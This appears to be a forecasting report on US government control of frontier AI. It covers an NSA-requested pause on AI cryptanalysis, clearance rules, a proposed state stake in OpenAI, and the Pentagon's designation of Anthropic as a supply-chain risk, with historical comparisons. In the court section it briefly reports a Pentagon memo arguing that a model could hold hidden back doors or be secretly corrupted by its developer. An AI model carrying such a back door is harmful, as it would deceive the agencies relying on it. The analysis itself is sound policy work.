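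How much the pause helps depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries on their own. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that held for cryptography, Chinese laboratories would match the Americans' October results in January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished replacing their own ciphers, and the pause would have gained defenders very little. But the estimates concern AI models in general, and a laboratory with an equally good model might not apply it to the same problems or give it as much computing power. If Chinese researchers could make the discoveries soon only by stealing American work, a pause would protect people for longer. Nobody outside the agencies and companies has the evidence to settle this, and the dispute is unlikely to end while the findings stay secret.

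The public evidence strongly supports withholding methods but gives only weak support for a long halt. A short halt while a company improves its security is easier to defend because it directly addresses concerns about theft. Anthropic's halt had lasted nearly two months by early December.

### Three proposed rules

The rules that the NSA reportedly shared with companies would work at different points:

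- People in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far customers can use commercial models to look for weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Companies have already partly moved towards the limit on customers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to prevent their use in developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards withdraw an ability rather than a model, much as Fable 5's filters do for hacking. Outside cryptographers may also lose a tool for testing ciphers they are trying to improve.

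The first look resembles the NSA's voluntary review of academic papers in the 1980s, though Reuters does not say whether a company could still publish against the agency's wishes. The proposal also raises an old worry that the NSA, which both secures communications and spies on them, could keep quiet about a flaw in order to use it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, as quoted by Wheatley, that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the agency acted at least partly as a shield, warning the public sooner than the companies had expected and telling organizations to change their ciphers.

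It is unknown how officials would enforce any of this. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally regulated the spread of American cryptography, and no statute plainly lets either require clearances for privately funded mathematics. The NSA may not need such a statute, since three companies reportedly stopped work at its request, a few months after an export letter had shut down two of Anthropic's models.

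### How a clearance works

A researcher cannot simply apply for a clearance. The usual process has five steps:

1. An employer or agency sponsors the person because a particular job requires access to classified information. A company normally needs a clearance of its own as well, and officials examine its foreign owners before they grant one.
2. The person fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, and foreign relatives and contacts.
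3. Investigators, most of them from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check records and interview people who know the applicant.
4. Officials weigh the results under thirteen guidelines, which include foreign influence and financial trouble.
5. The cleared person signs a lifelong promise of secrecy. Even then, he or she may see only what the job requires, and automated checks continue for as long as the clearance lasts.

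The main clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. In 2024 and 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average and a Secret one took four to five. These government figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Officials can grant interim clearances sooner and move important applicants up the queue. Without such help, a cryptographer who applied for a Top Secret clearance in January 2027 would start work around September, after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own ciphers. A clearance rule could therefore keep most of the staff it covered from working for months, even if officials didn't intend it to.

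Applicants who are refused a clearance have little recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one, and courts seldom question a refusal. That rule developed for people who wanted access to government secrets. If it were applied to private research, officials could decide who may work on a branch of mathematics, with almost no review by a judge.

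A clearance rule would hurt foreign staff most. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, reserves clearances for US citizens. An agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but only if investigators can check the past ten years of the person's life and the government could release the information to the person's own country. A clearance rule would exclude more of a laboratory's staff than the June export order that closed Fable 5, because that order treated permanent residents like citizens and a clearance rule would not.

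Geo News reports that companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to Americans. One source said that officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then bar them from seeing it. Nuclear scientists have worked under a similar rule since 1946, but under a statute that Congress debated in public.

### Cleared staff and cleared research

A growing number of cleared employees at an AI company would not show that such a rule was in force. A company that sells to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency needs staff who can enter secure buildings, see the customer's data and repair the product there. The company seeks this work by choice, its other staff work as before, and the same model can stay on public sale. Defence contractors and cloud providers have worked this way for decades.

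If clearance were a condition of research, an uncleared employee would have to stop all work on the subject, even if the government were not a customer and paid for nothing. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

Job advertisements can help outsiders tell whether a company requires clearances to serve government customers or because its research is controlled. An advertisement for someone to install software at a federal agency is almost as likely to require a clearance without research controls as with them, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. A clearance requirement for a mathematician on the company's own research team, with no apparent government customer, would be much stronger evidence of controls. It would also be much stronger evidence if foreign authors disappeared from a company's cryptography papers but not from its other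 papers.

### Former intelligence officers

The laboratories have also hired career security-agency staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI officer for nearly 24 years, has run its corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring the company's own employees. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

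The simplest explanation for the hiring is that foreign governments are trying to steal from these companies. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. Meta, which has had no comparable dispute with the government over a model, keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter. Any company with such valuable secrets would want people who know how spies work, so the hiring is weak evidence that the state is taking control.

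Appointing former officers could still make government control easier to introduce. They know the clearance system and the officials who run it, and a company that already vets its staff and logs who opens which files would have less to change if the NSA required those measures. But experienced insiders can also help a company resist, because they can tell a legally binding order from a request that it may refuse. Board seats and security posts are therefore weak signs of coming control, and a forecaster who has already counted the companies' cooperation with the NSA should raise the estimated probability by almost nothing because of them.

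### Whether any findings or weights are classified

No public evidence shows that the government has classified the weights of a commercial frontier model. The weights of models on general sale cannot be classified, because classified weights could not stay on the market. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased when the companies tested them, so outsiders cannot rule out secret restrictions on those models.

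It is harder to tell whether the findings are classified. Anything the NSA's analysts have written about them very probably is, since the government produced it. The companies own their notes and proofs, which is the main obstacle to classifying them. In the joint statement the companies say "we have restricted access to these findings", which is how a business describes its own confidentiality. Reuters' source described classification as a future possibility, so the companies' work had probably not been classified by early December.

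The small team that the NSA reportedly asked for could remove that obstacle if the agency paid for the team's work or gained control over the results by contract. The KMS Fusion case showed that such a contract need not involve payment.

The use of a model on a classified network does not show that the model itself is secret. A classified network is a set of government computers, cut off from the public internet, that may hold secret information. When an agency installs a commercial model there, it has to protect the questions its staff ask, the documents they supply and the answers they get. The weights are still a copy of a commercial product, and the company can go on selling other copies to anyone. If the agency trains its copy further on secret data, however, the new version may reveal some of that data, and the government could classify that version while the original stayed on sale.

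An agency's use of a restricted model also does not show that it controls the model. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos, when about 40 organizations had access. It was unclear how the agency used the model. DiMolfetta reported that in August the NSA wanted access to all models, but this too is only the access that a customer or tester has, and neither can keep a model from others.

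Classified findings would be harder to detect in AI than in wartime nuclear physics, where a sudden lack of published papers revealed the secret work. Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced that they will not publish their methods, so outsiders could not tell from a lack of publications whether the government had imposed secrecy.

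## Government stakes in AI companies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can gain power over an AI company by owning part of it or by being an important customer. In 2026 US officials discussed taking shares in the leading AI companies. The Pentagon also shut Anthropic out of its contracts after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. Neither step took a model off the market, and government ownership might help keep models available commercially.

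### Offers of shares in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters about a "concept" in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) collects the first reports of the plan. OpenAI would donate shares to the government, a public fund would hold them, and households might receive a dividend. OpenAI had proposed such a fund in a policy paper in April, and White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, its chief executive, for more than a year.

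That same week Senator Bernie Sanders, who is well to Trump's left, proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump replied that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics.

On July 2, the *Financial Times* reported the first figure for OpenAI's offer, a 5% stake. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the stake's value at $42.6 billion and adds that the plan may need an act of Congress. At the same valuation, Sanders's 50% would be worth $426 billion. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, PYMNTS, 2026).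 By early December, no company or official appeared to have announced an agreement.

The June restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cannot have started the talks, which were already over a year old when the report appeared. The restrictions did give OpenAI good reason to seek support in Washington, since only about 20 government-approved customers could use the model on July 2. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may want public goodwill, federal contracts or closer ties with the administration before it lists on the stock market.

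Whatever OpenAI's motive, both Trump and Sanders presented public ownership mainly as a way to share the industry's wealth. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that officials are concerned about misuse of the models as well as about who will benefit, but owning shares does little to prevent misuse. The offers are weak evidence that AI is being brought under national-security control, because a government with no interest in controlling AI might still want the money.

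### What a minority stake gives a government

Shares normally give their owner votes and a claim on profits, and a large investor can bargain for board seats or vetoes as well. The US government settled for less when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Intel's announcement of August 22, 2025 gave these terms:

- **Votes:** the government votes as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.
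- **Board seats:** it has none, and no special right to inside information.
- **Vetoes:** it has none. It does hold a warrant, a right to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.
- **Income:** it gains if the share price rises, and would receive its part of any dividend.

The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel, using grants it had already promised the company. By July 2026 it was Intel's largest shareholder, and its stake was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

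On paper, then, the government is mostly a passive investor. Its real influence over Intel may be greater, because two weeks before the deal Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, although he kept his job. But Trump had that influence before the government owned any shares, because he was President and was holding back grants.

A "golden share" gives its holder specific powers with little or no claim on profits. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel, and can use it to veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto foreign customers or the release of a new model. That would give it much more control than holding 5% or even 10% of the ordinary shares on the terms of its Intel stake. The terms of any deal therefore matter more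 to a forecast than the percentage. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to disclose those terms in its securities filings.

Owning shares also gives the government a reason to keep products on sale. Suppose that withdrawing its best model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion (the tenth is an invented figure). With the 5% stake OpenAI offered, the government would lose about $4 billion, too little to outweigh a serious security concern. With 50% it would lose about $43 billion, and voters would notice if households had come to expect a dividend.

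The incentive also applies only to companies in which the government owns shares. If the government held a stake in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, restricting an Anthropic model could raise the value of that stake. Officials reviewing Anthropic's unreleased models would then be judging a competitor of a company the government partly owned.

### US takeovers and stakes since 1917

Government stakes in companies have become common. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion between Trump's return to office in 2025 and July 2026. The table lists some of the best-known recent stakes alongside earlier rescues and wartime seizures.

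| What the government took | Start | Motive | Duration and exit | Effect on civilian customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private radio stations | April 1917 | War: control of communications | Almost 3 years; the Navy returned them | Amateurs had to stop transmitting until autumn 1919 |
| Railways | December 1917 | War: congestion | 26 months; Congress set terms for their return | Service continued, with military freight first |
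| Telegraph and telephone | August 1918 | War: control of communications | 12 months; returned to their owners | Service continued |
| Steel mills | April 1952 | Korean War: a threatened strike | 55 days; the Supreme Court ended it | The mills mostly kept working |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgage finance) | September 2008 | Financial rescue | About 18 years so far | Business continued |
| AIG (insurance), about 80% at first | September 2008 | Financial rescue | 4 years; sold the shares | Business continued |
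| General Motors, 61% | July 2009 | Industrial rescue | 4 years; sold the shares | Car sales continued |
| MP Materials (rare earths), about 15% | July 2025 | Security of supply | No exit known | Sales continued |
| Intel, about 10% | August 2025 | Security of supply, and help for a struggling company | No exit known | Sales continued |
| Lithium Americas, 5% | October 2025 | Security of supply | No exit known | None; its mine was still under construction |
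| Trilogy Metals, 10% | October 2025 | Security of supply | No exit known | None; its mines were not yet in operation |

Eight of the eleven cases had a security motive, and three were rescues during the financial crisis. None took a commercial product off general sale. Radio came closest, because amateurs lost the right to transmit for two and a half years. If radio is counted, the rate is one in eleven, or one in eight among the security cases. The sample is small and consists of famous cases. It leaves out dozens of seizures during the Second World War, many of them meant to end strikes.

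In most of these takeovers, officials feared a shortage of trains, steel or chips and stepped in to keep them available, which is the opposite of withdrawing them from the market. With radio, officials also worried about who was using it, which is closer to the worry about AI models that can find software flaws. In December 1918, after the fighting had stopped, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. Congress declined, and within a few years companies were selling radio sets to millions of households.

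Governments can also stop civilian sales without owning the companies involved. The War Production Board banned the manufacture of cars for civilians from February 1942 until the summer of 1945. The carmakers stayed in private hands and made tanks and aircraft engines instead. State ownership did keep fissile material off the market, but in that case Congress had created a monopoly by statute. An observer who waits for the government to buy an AI company could therefore miss a government order that takes AI off the commercial market.

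The steel case sets the main legal limit on a President who acts without Congress. Harry Truman ordered the seizure on April 8, 1952, and on June 2 the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Even this unusually fast case took 55 days. A challenge to the export order of June 12, 2026 that moved at the same speed would have ended on August 6, five weeks after the government lifted its controls.

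### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of a sale. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had special versions, called Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

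Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

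In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

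Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied to Amodei on February 24 that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, later made the same argument on constitutional grounds. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

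Both sides took reasonable bargaining positions. A military cannot base its plans on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation, and elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters. But a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. The legal dispute arose because Hegseth wanted to do more than that.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

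At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government purchases, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Trump had used that act in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors, and Joe Biden had used it in 2022 to increase the supply of infant formula. Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used the act to make developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of these uses forced a company to remove safety limits from its product.

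Claude Gov already existed and the two limits were contract terms, so Hegseth could have asked for the same model under a different contract. But Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values, and Claude might have refused some tasks even if the contract allowed them. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been a much larger demand, and harder to justify under a law about which orders a company must fill first.

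Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3.

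Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, saw a contradiction between the two threats, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The contradiction is only partial, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that combination is what makes a supply chain risky. An email from the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, undermines the government's account more than the contradiction does. On March 4, a day after the formal decision, he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

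### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two similar laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table compares the results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
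| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it deny Anthropic due process? | Yes | No |
| Result | Ends the government-wide ban and the ban on dealings with military contractors | Leaves the exclusion from Pentagon contracts in place |

Michael had written the government's case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He argued that an AI model is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and that a hostile company might disable or alter it during a war. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach Claude once the Pentagon has installed the model, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government then dropped the claim about access and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but it conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other AI models.

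Lin concluded that only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers, and that the government had lost trust in Anthropic because the company criticized the Pentagon in public. Michael had dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and officials had skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, which it based partly on the steel case, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked constitutional authority.

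The appeals court judged the same conduct under a 2018 law, which is worded differently from the 2010 law. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may commit sabotage, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a system. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to include skilful control without a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

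Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Almost every AI company sets terms of use, so that reading would give the Pentagon strong leverage in contract talks.

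The different wording explains only part of the conflict, because the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin examined the government's motives in detail and found its explanation implausible, while the appeals judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment on security. They had already done so on April 8, when they refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

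Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because she tested the government's reasons against its own emails and dates. The appeals ruling is a better guide to what courts will let officials do. It suggests that during a conflict a court may accept a security claim about an AI company on weak evidence, at least when the government is deciding what to buy for itself.

### The request for a rehearing

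On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says Hegseth denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that, if the ruling stands, the Pentagon could punish other American firms that refuse its demands.

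The rehearing request was still undecided on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases show that a reversal is possible, but calculating a base rate would also require the number of requests that failed. In most years, the full court rehears only a handful of cases. The split vote, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the importance of the question make this request stronger than a typical one, though its chance of success may still be no better than even.

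### Government work and commercial sales

The two sets of rulings left Anthropic with most of its customers. After the first decisions in the spring, MeriTalk reported that the company could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. These limits seem to have stayed the same after September, since Lin's ruling remained in effect.

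Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By July, investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion. The government cited the rising valuation as proof that the company had suffered little, but Lin answered that her March 26 order had blocked most of the measures.

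The formal designation is a sign of state control only in a narrow sense, because it barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national-security systems but did not cover its sales to ordinary customers. Hegseth did try to restrict those sales on February 27, when he told every company that does business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. But officials who wanted to reserve a model for national security would be unlikely to remove it from their own systems. Other parts of the government were meanwhile trying to get more of Anthropic's technology, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos. After winning in court in August, Anthropic said it still wanted to work with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

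Hegseth did not need the designation to stop buying Claude. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, lists the ordinary methods: ending contracts early, declining to renew them, or telling the main contractor on a project not to use Anthropic. Since he had these options, the choice of a harsher one is better evidence of the government's wish to punish or pressure a supplier than of its view of the model.

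Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors was the part of the dispute that came closest to taking Claude off the commercial market. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If Amazon had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic might have lost the computers that run Claude for the public. The formal designation in March was much narrower, and Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott. A new attempt to cut a laboratory off from its cloud or chip suppliers would be far stronger evidence of a coming withdrawal from the market than the loss of defence contracts.

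## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments have often restricted technologies but have seldom taken one away from people who were already buying it. The table compares sixteen cases. Its fifth column gives the time between the first sign visible to outsiders and the restriction.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | First visible sign | Sign to restriction | Target | Duration and end |
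|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research and power | Fission; World War II | Voluntary silence, then the Atomic Energy Act | Fission papers vanish, June 1940 | 2 years to Army control | Research, people, ownership | 8-year monopoly, then licences; weapons data still secret |
| Gas centrifuges | A cheaper route to bomb material | Atomic Energy Act | Permit rule, April 1961 | 4–8 years until private work stopped | Research | Lasted past the 1960s |
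| *Progressive* article | Hydrogen-bomb design | Court injunction | The lawsuit, 1979 | Under a month | Publication | 6 months; a newspaper printed the information |
| Academic cryptography | Strong codes from outside the NSA | None; a request | Meyer's letter, July 1977 | 4 years to voluntary review | Research | About 10 years; authors drifted away |
| Two encryption inventions, 1978 | Patent applications | Invention Secrecy Act | Press coverage | Restriction came first | Inventions | 8 weeks and about 6 months; protests |
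| Encryption exports | Foreign use of strong codes | Export law | The published control list | None | Products sold abroad | Until January 2000; commercial demand |
| Wartime patents | World War II | Secrecy orders | Law of July 1940 | Under 6 months | Inventions | Up to 5 years; mass cancellation |
| Private radio | World War I | Wartime powers | US entry into the war, April 1917 | Under a month | Ownership and use | Amateurs silent for 2½ years; the Navy gave up control |
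| Civilian cars | World War II | War production order | US entry into the war, December 1941 | 2 months | Products | About 3½ years; the war ended |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | None; the company's choice | The announcement, April 2026 | None | Product | 63 days until a filtered model of its class |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | Export law | Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | 10 days | Products | 18 days; a settlement |
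| GPT-5.6 | Officials' security concerns | None; a request | Report of Altman's memo, June 25, 2026 | 1 day | Product | 13 days; official clearance |
| Review before release | Cyber abilities | Voluntary scheme | Executive Order 14409 | 23 days to the first customer list | Launch dates and early customers | Still running |
| AI cryptography research | Weak ciphers | None; a request | News reports, December 2026 | Restriction came first, by about 2 months | Research | No announced end |
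| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Limits on military use | Procurement law | Hegseth's ultimatum, February 2026 | 3 days | Sales to one customer | Still in force; in court |
| Intel | Security of chip supply | Share purchase | Trump's demand that its chief resign | 2 weeks | Ownership | Still in force; sales continue |

Only cars and Fable 5 left general sale in the United States after the public had begun to buy them. Cars were off sale for about three and a half years and Fable 5 for 18 days. The Navy's control of radio came close, because it silenced amateurs who already owned working sets.

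The longest restrictions resulted from a war or an act of Congress. In June 2026 officials acted much more quickly, by letter and by request, and both of those restrictions ended within three weeks. The difference in length is partly due to timing, because no restriction that began in 2026 could have lasted more than about eleven months by early December, and several are still in force.

The table also overstates how readily governments act, because people remember the technologies that officials restricted. A fairer comparison would also include technologies that officials thought dangerous but left on sale.

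### Three technologies that stayed on sale

Satellite imagery worried officials because an enemy could use it to watch troops and bases. Congress let private companies apply for licences in 1992, and a presidential policy of March 1994 opened the way to images that show objects about a metre across. Ikonos, the first American commercial satellite that could take them, reached orbit in September 1999. Its licence let the government stop it from photographing a particular area, a power known as shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of the area for about two months. In 2014 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit on detail from 50 centimetres to 25.

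The Global Positioning System could guide a missile as well as a ship. From March 1990 the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing position errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice on May 1, 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold. Export rules still covered receivers that worked at missile speeds and altitudes.

Supercomputers can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. American buyers needed no licence, but exporters faced limits that depended on the machine's speed and destination. From 1995, civilian buyers in China and Russia could buy machines of up to 7 billion theoretical operations per second without a licence. By 2002 the limit had risen about 27-fold, to 190 billion, because ordinary computers had become much faster.

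In all three cases officials limited a feature of the product, such as its detail, accuracy or speed, and left the rest alone. Fable 5's filters limit hacking in the same way, but a model that resisted its developer's control would have no such feature to limit.

These three cases are also famous, so including them removes only part of the bias. Counting technologies that worried officials for a few months and then dropped out of the record would lower the withdrawal rate further.

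### Four possible causes of lasting withdrawal

Four conditions might explain why some technologies stay unavailable to the public for years: the state controls a key input, no other country has an equivalent, there are few civilian buyers, or the country has mobilized for war.

| Technology | State held a key input | US alone had it | Small civilian market | Wartime mobilization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
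| Nuclear power, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Just ended | State monopoly for 8 years |
| Radio, 1917 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Amateurs silent for 2½ years |
| Cars, 1942 | No | No | No | Yes | No civilian production for about 3½ years |
| Gas centrifuges, 1960s | Yes | No | Yes | No | Private research stopped |
| Satellite positioning, 1990 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Available, with limits |
| Satellite imagery, 1994 | No | No | Yes | No | On sale, with limits |
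| Supercomputers, 1990s | No | No | Yes | No | On sale, with export limits |
| Encryption for Americans, 1990s | No | No | No | No | On sale |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | No | For some months at a time | No | No | Mostly on sale, with filters |

Mobilization is the best predictor of a long loss of public access. A world war was under way or had just ended in each of the three cases where the public went without the technology for years. A small market predicts little by itself, since imagery, positioning and supercomputers all had one and the public did not go without them for years. This is a rough test because there are so few cases and the yes-or-no entries simplify a good deal.

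### Computing power in private hands

A government that controls a key input can withdraw a technology, but that control doesn't give it a reason to. The US government owned every GPS satellite and could have kept the signal for itself. Instead, it gave civilians a less accurate signal for ten years and then a more accurate one.

Computing power is the scarce input in AI, and private companies hold it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. To create a state monopoly, a government would have to take over or override contracts on that scale. Licensing the largest sites would be much easier, but a licensed company can still sell its AI commercially.

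### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign competition has usually loosened American controls, though slowly. It helped to end the federal government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, and strong foreign ciphers were on sale for years before the United States relaxed its export rules on encryption. For AI, the most useful measure of this pressure is how far the best open-weight models trail the best models on sale, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

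*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a proprietary model on public sale first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

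The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier flagship releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

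The gap also depends on the task. In June 2026, *中美大模型2026年差距判断*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, estimated that Chinese models needed another one to two years to match American ones on long, complex coding tasks. Two months later, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Kimi K3 was new that summer, which may explain some of the disagreement.

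If officials withdrew every American model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers would be left with models about three months behind. Foreign buyers could switch at once, and the withdrawn models' abilities would probably reach the open market within the year anyway. A long withdrawal of a general-purpose model would therefore sacrifice a lot of sales for a limited security benefit. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones, which gives officials another reason to keep American models on sale.

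Two things weaken this argument. Raschka compares only models sold to the public, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lead in unreleased models could be longer. Chinese developers may also learn from American models by distillation. If those models left the market, they would have less to copy, and the lag might grow.

### Beijing's controls on its own companies

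The supply of Chinese models depends on Beijing, which tightened its hold on people, ownership and technology during 2026.

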